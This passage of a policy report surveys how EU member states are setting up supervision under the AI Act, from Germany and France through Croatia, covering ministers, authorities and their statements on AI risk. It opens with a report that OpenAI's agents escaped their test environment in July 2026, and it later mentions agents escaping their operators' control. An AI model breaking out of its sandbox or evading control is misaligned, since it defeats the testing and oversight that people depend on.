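Wildberger's statements on AI risk became sharper after OpenAI's agents escaped their test in July. On 30 July he told Reuters that the incident showed the need for stronger safeguards and greater European self-sufficiency, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *German Minister Urges Faster AI Self-Sufficiency After OpenAI Test Breach* (2026). In early September he said "the risks are real" and called for international oversight of AI modelled on nuclear oversight, as *Wildberger fordert globale KI-Behörde nach Vorbild der Atomaufsicht* (2026) reports.

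The obvious template for an AI agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors can count and seal uranium, but somebody can copy a trained AI model in minutes, so an AI agency would do better to watch the large data centres and chips needed for training. It would also need the consent of the states that have them.

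His ministry recognised this, and a spokesperson said on 14 September that effective oversight had to include the United States and China and that Germany would raise the matter in the G7, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Almanya yapay zeka denetimine ABD ve Çin'in katılmasını istedi*. China is not in the G7, so this could only be a first step. The ministry took AI companies' warnings seriously and called models that break out of test environments "a completely new threat scenario". But it rejected the companies' calls to slow down, saying a halt was not a viable option for Europe because its digital sovereignty depended on further development.

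*Wildberger fordert mehr Sicherheit von KI-Unternehmen* (2026) reports that Germany then signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, and that on 29 September Wildberger again warned about AI that acts autonomously and demanded more safety from companies.

By November Wildberger was talking mostly about growth. At the government's Digital Summit he divided people into a "Team No" and a "Team Yes", and invited everyone to join him in the second. Menhard (2026), in *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission*, says he put those who point to the risks of AI in "Team No", though he had pointed to risks himself in September. Her report is openly critical of him, but she also quotes an open-source business association and a civil rights group who found that the summit left little room for asking what AI should be used for. Wildberger wanted large-scale deregulation and a clear plan for computing power. On 19 November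 he told Euronews that Europe had to catch up with the United States and China. According to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, on 1 December he predicted strong growth and new jobs from AI, but called the harder start for young people at work a task for a generation.

On the day of the reports about a global authority, he also predicted growth of up to five percent (*Wildberger: KI kann Deutschland zu fünf Prozent Wachstum führen*, 2026), so it would be too simple to say that he changed his mind. The two messages are compatible if the danger comes from a few very capable models, mostly American, and the growth from German companies using AI. They fit less well with his wish for Europe to build such models itself. Menhard also notes that the Canadian company Cohere has bought Aleph Alpha, one of the two firms that the objection of November 2023 was meant to protect.

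### France

France has had a junior minister for digital affairs throughout the period, usually attached to the economy ministry. Mounir Mahjoubi held the post when President Macron launched the national AI strategy in March 2018. Cédric O followed from 2019 to 2022, then Jean-Noël Barrot until early 2024 and Marina Ferrari until September 2024. Clara Chappaz, who had run the government's start-up programme, was the first with AI in her title. Anne Le Hénanff succeeded her in October 2025 as minister delegate for AI and digital affairs.

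The ministers who have held the post have been fairly consistent about the AI Act. The day after the December 2023 deal on the Act, Barrot said France would study whether it preserved Europe's ability to develop its own AI. In November 2025, a month after Le Hénanff took office, France and Germany asked for a twelve-month delay to the rules for high-risk systems. We found no newer statement by Le Hénanff on the risks of advanced models, although France joined the Finnish-Norwegian call.

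France would rely on existing bodies to supervise AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, the bill would make the consumer protection and competition directorate (DGCCRF) the coordinator of market surveillance and the single point of contact. In its plan of September 2025, the government gave the data protection authority, the CNIL, much of the work on biometrics, employment and policing. The media regulator Arcom would deal with deepfakes, the banking supervisor with credit and insurance, and the highest courts with AI used by judges.

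The DGCCRF is part of the economy ministry, so it is not an independent authority, but it is a sensible coordinator for consumer products because it already has inspectors all over the country. The plan avoids the worst part of the Italian and German problem by having the CNIL, which the government does not direct, supervise the police's use of AI. The drawback is complexity, since an employer that buys a recruitment tool with a chatbot attached might have to deal with both the CNIL and the DGCCRF.

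France also has an institute for evaluating advanced AI, INESIA, which the government set up in January 2025 as a network of existing agencies and laboratories. Like its planned German counterpart, it has no regulatory powers.

### Spain

Nadia Calviño, Spain's economy minister, took over digital affairs in January 2020 and published the national AI strategy that December. Her state secretary for digitalisation and AI was Carme Artigas, who later became a Council negotiator. Spain created a separate ministry for digital transformation in November 2023 under José Luis Escrivá. He left in September 2024 to become governor of the central bank, and Óscar López replaced him. López was in office in 2025, with María González Veracruz as state secretary for digitalisation and AI.

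Spain was the first member state to set up an agency specifically to supervise AI. The government approved the statute of the Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency (AESIA) in August 2023, before negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, and the agency began work in A Coruña in 2024. AESIA is Spain's single point of contact and one of several market surveillance authorities. It also advises companies and took part in Spain's sandbox for high-risk systems.

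Spain's law on the good use and governance of AI was still a draft in June 2026. The cabinet first approved the draft in March 2025. It makes the data protection agency responsible for AI in biometrics and border control, the judiciary's governing council for AI in the courts, and the electoral board for AI in elections. It also sets penalties, which the AI Act leaves partly to national law. Until the law passes, AESIA, the Spanish AI supervision agency, can investigate and advise, but its fines would be open to legal challenge.

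AESIA's independence is also in some doubt. It is legally autonomous, but it belongs to the digital ministry, and the state secretary who promotes AI presides over it. The draft would make the ministry's directorate-general for AI the notifying authority, so one ministry would fund AI, approve the certifiers and house the main supervisor. The draft would also assign the most sensitive uses to other bodies, which would reduce this problem considerably and is a good reason to pass the law soon.

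### The Netherlands

The Dutch economy ministry published the first AI action plan in October 2019, under state secretary Mona Keijzer. The lead on AI then moved to the interior ministry, where Alexandra van Huffelen was state secretary for digitalisation from January 2022 to July 2024. Zsolt Szabó succeeded her and served for less than a year, until his party left the government. Eddie van Marum then replaced him. Rob Jetten's government, which took office in February 2026, created a post for the digital economy and sovereignty at the economy ministry and gave it to Willemijn Aerdts. The latest confirmation that she held it dates from early 2026.

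Dutch politicians had reason to worry about algorithms earlier than most politicians in other countries, because the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an automated risk score. The affair brought down the government in January 2021. Since 2023, the data protection authority has had a department that coordinates the supervision of algorithms.

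Under the Dutch draft law of April 2026, ten authorities would supervise AI in their own sectors, and each would also be a notifying authority, according to the Future of Life Institute. The ten include the central bank and the financial markets authority. The data protection authority and the State Inspectorate for Digital Infrastructure (RDI) would coordinate them jointly, and the RDI would be the contact point.

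The data protection authority understands discrimination and privacy, and the RDI understands technical standards and products, so there is a reason to have two coordinators even if it looks clumsy. They had also worked on the design together and published joint recommendations. A weakness of the design is that all ten bodies would approve certifiers, which would duplicate a lot of expertise for a small number of applicants. A Dutch bill normally has to go to the Council of State before parliament debates it, so a law by the end of 2026 would be surprisingly quick.

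### Poland

Marek Zagórski was Poland's digital minister from 2018 to 2020. Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki then took over the portfolio, and his government adopted the national AI policy in December 2020. Janusz Cieszyński ran digital affairs for him from 2021 and became minister in 2023. Krzysztof Gawkowski, a deputy prime minister from the Left, has headed the restored ministry since December 2023, with Dariusz Standerski as the deputy minister responsible for AI. Both were in office in 2025.

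Gawkowski is one of Europe's more combative digital ministers. In July 2025, after the chatbot Grok insulted Polish politicians, he said he would report its maker, xAI, to the European Commission, and argued that freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to AI.

Poland's bill would create a Commission on the Development and Safety of AI as market surveillance authority and single point of contact, while the digital minister would be the notifying authority. The 2024 draft gave existing regulators, including those for competition, finance and telecommunications, seats on the commission so that a single supervisor could still draw on their expertise. But the commission would need a budget and specialists from its first day, and Polish technology companies can pay those specialists more. Its name also implies that it would have to promote AI as well as police it.

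Poland's lower house passed the bill on 11 June 2026, and it was still waiting for the Senate on 17 June. The Senate was unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Donald Tusk's governing coalition has a majority there. President Karol Nawrocki, an opponent of the coalition, can veto laws, and the coalition lacks the three-fifths majority needed to override him. In January 2026 he vetoed a law implementing the EU's rules for online platforms, saying it would allow censorship. The bill to create an AI supervisor is a less obvious target, but he could veto it too.

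### Sweden

Sweden published its national approach to AI in May 2018. Responsibility for digital policy then passed from Peter Eriksson to Anders Ygeman in 2019 and to Khashayar Farmanbar in 2021. Erik Slottner took over in October 2022 as minister for public administration and chaired the Council's digital ministers in early 2023. The government listed him in that post on 12 June 2026, but he may have left after the parliamentary election in September.

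The clearest Swedish criticism of the Act came from the prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, who in June 2025 called the EU's AI rules confusing and wanted to pause them because companies had to comply before the technical standards existed. The Omnibus later reflected much of that argument.

On 12 June 2026 the Swedish government appointed five existing bodies as competent authorities, according to Regeringskansliet's *Uppdrag att vara nationella behöriga myndigheter enligt AI-förordningen* (2026). They are the Post and Telecom Authority (PTS), the privacy authority, the financial supervisor, the Medical Products Agency and the accreditation board. Under the earlier proposal, PTS was to coordinate them and be the single point of contact, and the accreditation board and the Medical Products Agency were to be notifying authorities.

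Five days later, the Future of Life Institute still described Sweden's plans as a proposal. Sweden had got further than its place in this group suggests, and an order was a quick way to do that before August. The government can instruct agencies by order, but parliament normally has to pass a law before an agency can fine a company.

### Czechia

The Czech industry and trade ministry has been responsible for AI since it wrote the 2019 strategy under Karel Havlíček. Jozef Síkela and then Lukáš Vlček succeeded him, and Havlíček returned in December 2025 as first deputy prime minister in Andrej Babiš's government. Ivan Bartoš, who chaired the Council's talks in 2022, was in charge of digitalisation at another ministry until September 2024.

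The Czech bill would make the telecommunications office (ČTÚ) the main market surveillance authority, and would make the office for standards, metrology and testing the notifying authority. This division makes sense because a standards office already deals with testing laboratories, and neither body has the task of attracting AI companies.

### Slovakia

Slovakia's ministry of investments, regional development and informatisation is responsible for AI. It was formed in 2020 from a deputy prime minister's office that Richard Raši had run since 2018. Veronika Remišová was the ministry's first head and served until 2023. Raši took over that autumn, and Samuel Migaľ replaced him in March 2025.

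The draft law names an Office for Digital Integrity as market surveillance authority and single point of contact. The data protection office and the justice ministry would supervise particular sectors, and the office for standardisation, metrology and testing would be the notifying authority. If the justice ministry is to supervise AI in the courts, that role will be hard to reconcile with the Act's stricter rule on independence, because the ministry has an interest in how courts work.

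### Luxembourg

Xavier Bettel was prime minister, digital minister and media minister when Luxembourg published its first AI strategy in 2019. Since November 2023, Stéphanie Obertin has been responsible for digitalisation and research, and Elisabeth Margue, who is also justice minister, for media and connectivity. Luxembourg published a new AI strategy in May 2025.

Luxembourg's Bill 8476, introduced in December 2024, would make the National Commission for Data Protection (CNPD) the main market surveillance authority and single point of contact. The accreditation office, the medicines agency and the government's data protection commissioner would be notifying authorities. No other state in this group would give its data protection authority such a leading role. The CNPD already has the independence that the Act requires for supervising police and border uses of AI, so Luxembourg avoids the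 German argument about a special chamber. The CNPD knows less about the safety of machines or medical devices, but that is probably acceptable in a country with few manufacturers.

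## At an earlier stage in June 2026: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece, Latvia, Portugal and Romania

Greece's parliament passed a law in July 2026 that names both kinds of authority, which puts Greece ahead of most of the states that already had bills in June. For the other eight states, searches up to early December found no law or decree appointing a supervisor, though Austria's government hopes to agree on one by the end of the year.

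### Greece

Kyriakos Pierrakakis became the first head of Greece's digital governance ministry in July 2019. Dimitris Papastergiou, a former mayor, succeeded him in June 2023 and was still minister in July 2026. The ministry now has AI in its name, and The Legal 500 reports that the government added a special secretariat for AI and data governance in January 2026.

Greece regulated AI before the EU did. Law 4961/2022 requires public bodies to assess the impact of their algorithms and employers to tell staff when AI affects recruitment or working conditions, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). In October 2023 Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis set up an advisory committee on AI under Constantinos Daskalakis, a computer scientist at MIT. The committee published proposals for a national plan a year later, but it has no role in enforcement.

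Greece's bill to implement the AI Act opened for public comment on 21 June, as Euro2day's *Bill on the Implementation of the AI Act in Greece* (2026) reports, and became Law 5321/2026 within weeks. According to PwC's *New national framework for the implementation of the AI Act in Greece* (2026), the data protection authority is the single point of contact and supervises the bans, the listed high-risk uses and the transparency rules, while the telecommunications regulator, EETT, is the notifying authority. The law also makes it a crime to remove the labels from deepfakes, according to iefimerida's *Greek Parliament Passes AI Regulation Law*.

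The Hellenic Data Protection Authority's *Legal Framework* adds that the authority will assess certain high-risk systems itself. The AI Act requires this for some biometric systems that police, immigration and asylum authorities use, although it looks like a conflict of interest. Capacity is a bigger worry, because the authority already enforces data protection law and must now also check recruitment tools, exam software and chatbots.

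Papastergiou told parliament that he wanted "innovation with regulation". He said in committee that 80% of Greeks fear AI, although Greece was one of the first countries to adopt it, as iefimerida's *Greek Parliament Committee Advances AI Regulation Bill Amid Opposition Pushback* reports.

### Austria

Margarete Schramböck, Austria's minister for digital and economic affairs for most of the time from 2018 to 2022, published the national AI strategy with the innovation ministry in 2021. The digital portfolio then went to three state secretaries in turn: Florian Tursky in May 2022, Claudia Plakolm in early 2024 and Alexander Pröll, who works in the chancellery, in March 2025. Pröll was still in office on 21 November 2026.

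Since early 2024, Austria's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, RTR, has run an AI Service Desk that explains the AI Act to companies and the public. The desk can tell an employer that a recruitment tool probably counts as high-risk, but it cannot demand the tool's documentation, order changes or impose a fine. In 2023, the previous government planned for the desk to become a market surveillance authority.

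Süleyman Zorba, the digital spokesman of the opposition Greens, complained in a July press release, APA-OTS's *Grüne/Zorba* (2026), that the coalition had instead spent a year arguing over who should be in charge. His party was in government when the desk opened, so he was partly defending its work. But Pröll has since confirmed the core of the complaint. News.at's *Pröll* (2026) reports that he blamed the delay on differing views about the basic structure and was confident of having an AI complaints office by the end of the year. NEOS, the smallest coalition party, wants one authority for everything digital. Whatever its structure, the new office will need powers to investigate if it is to do more than the existing service desk.

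On 28 September the newspaper Heute published an interview with Pröll, *KI außer Kontrolle?* (2026), under a headline saying he favoured rules like those for nuclear weapons. APA-OTS's *KIPPPUNKT* (2026) summarises his speech of 19 November, in which he took seriously the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warning that AI is developing faster than people's ability to control it. He backed a UN centre in Vienna where experts would study the most capable systems, but said this was expressly not about new bans or more regulation. Nuclear arms control relies on bans and inspections, so either the headline overstated his view or he had softened it by November.

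### Belgium

Two ministers for the digital agenda, Alexander De Croo and Philippe De Backer, were responsible for AI4Belgium, the expert group that drew up a plan for AI in 2019, according to *La Belgique a (enfin) un plan stratégique pour l’intelligence artificielle* (Wery, 2019). Mathieu Michel was state secretary for digitalisation from October 2020 until February 2025. Vanessa Matz, a full minister, then took over digitalisation along with the civil service, public enterprises and science policy. She was in office on 21 November 2026.

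Belgium's federal coalition agreement for 2025 to 2029 points to the telecommunications regulator, BIPT, as the main market surveillance authority. The agreement binds only the parties that signed it, so BIPT still needs a law giving it the powers. The country's language communities regulate the media, so the federal government may also have to negotiate part of the arrangement with them, as it did for the EU's law on online platforms.

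In July 2026 the Belgian government agreed to create a Federal Digital Agency, which Matz said could save about 100 million euros, according to Telecompaper's *Belgian govt approves new federal digital agency* (2026). The agency will coordinate the government's own IT and will not supervise AI.

Matz has been more willing than most digital ministers to ask for stricter rules. At the end of July 2025, Belgium voted against the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models because of copyright concerns, she explained in The Brussels Times' *Belgium votes against EU AI code of conduct amid copyright concerns*. In November 2026 she announced two bills on online abuse, including sexual deepfakes, that would let courts temporarily ban offenders from social media (The Brussels Times' *Federal digitalisation minister to crack down on cyberbullying* (2026)). The bills would punish people who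 spread such images, which would complement the AI Omnibus ban on the systems that make them. Searches found no statement by Matz on the risks of the most advanced models.

### Portugal

AI Portugal 2030, the national strategy, dates from 2019, when Manuel Heitor was science minister. It was mainly a plan for research, education and the use of AI in public administration, and it did not create an office responsible for AI. Responsibility for AI went to successive secretaries of state: André de Aragão Azevedo from 2019, Mário Campolargo from 2022 and Alberto Rodrigues da Silva from 2024. Bernardo Correia, who had run Google's Portuguese business, became secretary of state for digitalisation in June 2025, under the minister for state reform, Gonçalo Matias. The latest confirmation that he held the post is from 2025.

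The strategy was succeeded by the National AI Agenda, which the government approved in January 2026 with an action plan up to 2030. PLMJ's *National Artificial Intelligence Agenda 2026-2030* (2026) describes the agenda's aims as productivity, innovation and a more modern state.

In September 2025 Correia announced that ANACOM, the communications regulator, would be the market surveillance authority and single point of contact. *AI laws and regulation in Portugal*, by the law firm CMS, treats this as a formal designation. The Future of Life Institute still counted it as only an announcement nine months later, and the Commission's list of contact points had no Portuguese entry in spring 2026. The institute's reading is more convincing, because a secretary of state cannot give a regulator the power to impose fines by announcing it. Nobody had identified a notifying authority by June.

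Portugal's position is easy to misread because in April 2026 Law 12-A/2026 put ANACOM in charge of supervising online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act (Costa e Silva, 2026, *Portugal establishes ANACOM as the national digital service coordinator*). The law gives ANACOM powers over a social network based in Portugal, but not over a bank's credit-scoring system. Parliament could use the law as a model for AI supervision. No dated statement by Correia on AI risk turned up.

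### Romania

Romania created a ministry for research, innovation and digitalisation in December 2020, and Ciprian Teleman was its first minister. Sebastian Burduja held the post from 2022 to 2023. In March 2023 he and the prime minister, Nicolae Ciucă, presented "Ion", an AI adviser that was supposed to tell the government what citizens were writing online. Bogdan Ivan succeeded Burduja, and the government adopted a national AI strategy in 2024. At the end of that year digital affairs moved to the economy ministry, where Radu Miruță replaced Ivan in June 2025 and Irineu Darău took over that December. No source from the autumn of 2026 confirms who holds the post, and searches found no recent ministerial statement on AI risk.

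On 12 March 2026 the Romanian government adopted a memorandum on AI supervision. It proposes ANCOM, the communications regulator, as market surveillance authority and single point of contact, and the Authority for the Digitalisation of Romania as notifying authority. The government acknowledges in the memorandum that the deadline for naming these authorities had already passed (ANCOM, 2026).

The data protection authority would supervise AI in biometrics, policing, migration and the courts. As in Luxembourg, this avoids a dispute over independence like Germany's. The digitalisation authority is a less natural choice because it builds IT systems for the state, though that matters less for a notifying authority.

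EUAA, the EU's asylum agency, records that the government "designated" the data protection authority at its March meeting. But on 24 July ANCOM described its role as proposed and said that Romania still had to adopt national legislation. ANCOM's account is safer to rely on, because ANCOM would know if it already had the powers. The memorandum makes clear which bodies the government wants, so a company can reasonably prepare to deal with them.

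### Latvia

Latvia's ministry of smart administration and regional development, which has had several names, has been responsible for AI. According to the State Audit Office of Latvia, the ministry prepared the first government report on AI, which the cabinet took note of in 2020. Juris Pūce and Artūrs Toms Plešs headed the ministry between 2019 and 2022, followed by Māris Sprindžuks, Inga Bērziņa from 2023 and Raimonds Čudars from March 2025. Latvia held a parliamentary election in October 2026, and searches found no later source that names the minister, so Čudars may have left. Searches also found no dated statement on AI risk by any of the five ministers, although Latvia signed the Finnish-Norwegian call in September.

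Two records of who supervises AI in Latvia differ, but both are probably accurate. In spring 2026 the European Commission listed the Consumer Rights Protection Centre as Latvia's single point of contact, without marking the decision as pending. In June the Future of Life Institute described the centre's role as a suggestion in a ministry report. Latvia seems to have notified the Commission of the choice made in the report before any law gave the centre its powers. A company can rely on the Commission's list to find out whom to write to, but the institute's description is more useful for finding out who can fine it.

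Latvia's plan is among those that spread responsibility most widely in the EU. An announcement by the Latvian Ministry of Smart Administration and Regional Development names 13 bodies, from the railway inspectorate to the Bank of Latvia. Three are security or intelligence services, an odd choice because the job includes taking complaints from the public. The data inspectorate would oversee the rules on banned practices.

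Latvia's parliament created an Artificial Intelligence Centre to bring companies, universities and the state together, and since 11 February 2026 the Ombudsman has had powers under the AI Act to protect fundamental rights, according to BDO's *Legislation Newsletter* (2026). But the Ombudsman would have to pass a suspected breach to a supervisor that does not yet have full powers.

### Estonia

Until 2024 Estonia's economy ministry was responsible for digital affairs, and the ministers changed often. Kert Kingo, Kaimar Karu and Raul Siem held the digital brief between 2019 and early 2021, followed by Andres Sutt, Kristjan Järvan and Tiit Riisalo. The national AI strategy dates from 2019. Estonians call an AI application a "kratt", after a creature in folklore that does its master's chores and turns on him if he leaves it idle.

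In July 2024 Liisa-Ly Pakosta became minister of justice and digital affairs, and the digital officials followed her to the justice ministry. The transfer took a while, and the economy ministry still represented Estonia at the AI Board that September. The move makes some sense, because AI policy since 2024 has consisted largely of preparing legislation, which is a justice ministry's job. But Estonia had appointed neither kind of authority by June 2026, and no bill has appeared since.

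Pakosta was in office in 2025. Searches found no dated statement by her on the AI Act. The clearest recent Estonian position comes from the prime minister, Kristen Michal, who on 17 June 2026 backed a proposal to give AI agents digital identities, so they can act for a person or company within set limits and others can check what they did. He said Estonia could shape one of the standards of the next digital age, according to the Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026).

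The idea suits a country where nearly everyone already has a digital identity. It would help a bank establish who is responsible for an agent that orders a payment. It would be less useful against an agent that escapes its operator's control, since such an agent has no reason to identify itself. Estonia also signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, which addresses that danger more directly.

### Bulgaria

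Bulgaria held seven parliamentary elections between April 2021 and October 2024, and the minister responsible for AI changed several times. The transport ministry wrote the country's main AI policy document in December 2020. According to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, a new ministry of electronic governance took over coordinating it a year later. Its first minister was Bozhidar Bozhanov, followed by Georgi Todorov, Alexander Yolovski and, from April 2024, Valentin Mundrov.

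Yolovski attended as deputy minister when the Council adopted the AI Act in May 2024. BTA's *Bulgaria Supports Newly Adopted EU Act on Artificial Intelligence* reports that he stressed the role business, academia and civil society should play in carrying out the new digital laws.

The state's own work went slowly. The minister was to set up a working group by the end of 2025, and the group was to draft the national rules by March 2026. BTA's *Bulgaria Still Lacks Oversight of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the ministry admitted the group was not yet operational and penalties remained unclear. The government resigned in December 2025, which probably added to the delay. A draft decision would make the national accreditation service the notifying authority, according to an April 2026 note on the PAI Platform, a secondary source that is hard to check. Searches found no later decision or information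 on who would investigate systems already in use.

By May 2026 Bulgaria had a ministry of innovation and digital transformation under Ivan Vasilev. The latest source showing him in office dates from mid-2026. In BTA's *Bulgaria Advances as Regional AI Centre* (2026), he called AI "the infrastructure of the future" and Bulgaria a regional hub for it. He was addressing a forum on scientific cooperation, which helps explain why he spoke mainly about opportunities, but searches found no statement by him on risk or the AI Act. His wish to make Bulgaria a hub also gives him a practical reason to finish the rules, since companies there do not know what penalties they face.

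### Croatia

For years, a central state office for the development of the digital society ran Croatia's digital policy under state secretary Bernard Gršić. The office still represented Croatia on the AI Board in September 2024, but the political lead had passed to Damir Habijan, who became minister of justice, public administration and digital transformation in May 2024. The latest source that shows him in office is from February 2026.

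His ministry is also writing the national AI plan. In May 2025 Habijan said the plan would cover 2026 to 2028 and include deadlines and budgets, and he warned of major shifts in the job market (bne IntelliNews, *Croatia to launch AI development plan*, 2025). At a later meeting with the American Chamber of Commerce, officials presented a draft that runs until 2032 (AmCham Croatia, *Digital Economy and AI*). At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Habijan spoke mostly about institutional support for Croatian companies.

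Croatia has no market surveillance or notifying authority, and searches found no bill to appoint either. Despite its title, the notice *List of competent authorities under Artificial Inteligence Act notified* on the website of the Ministry of Justice, Public Administration and Digital Transformation covers only the bodies that protect fundamental rights.

Croatia amended its criminal code in 2025 to create an offence of endangering life or property with an AI system, as Mendusic Skugor notes in *AI Legislative Guide*. A prosecutor can therefore act after somebody has used AI dangerously, but no Croatian authority can yet use the AI Act to make a company fix a faulty system before it hurts anyone.
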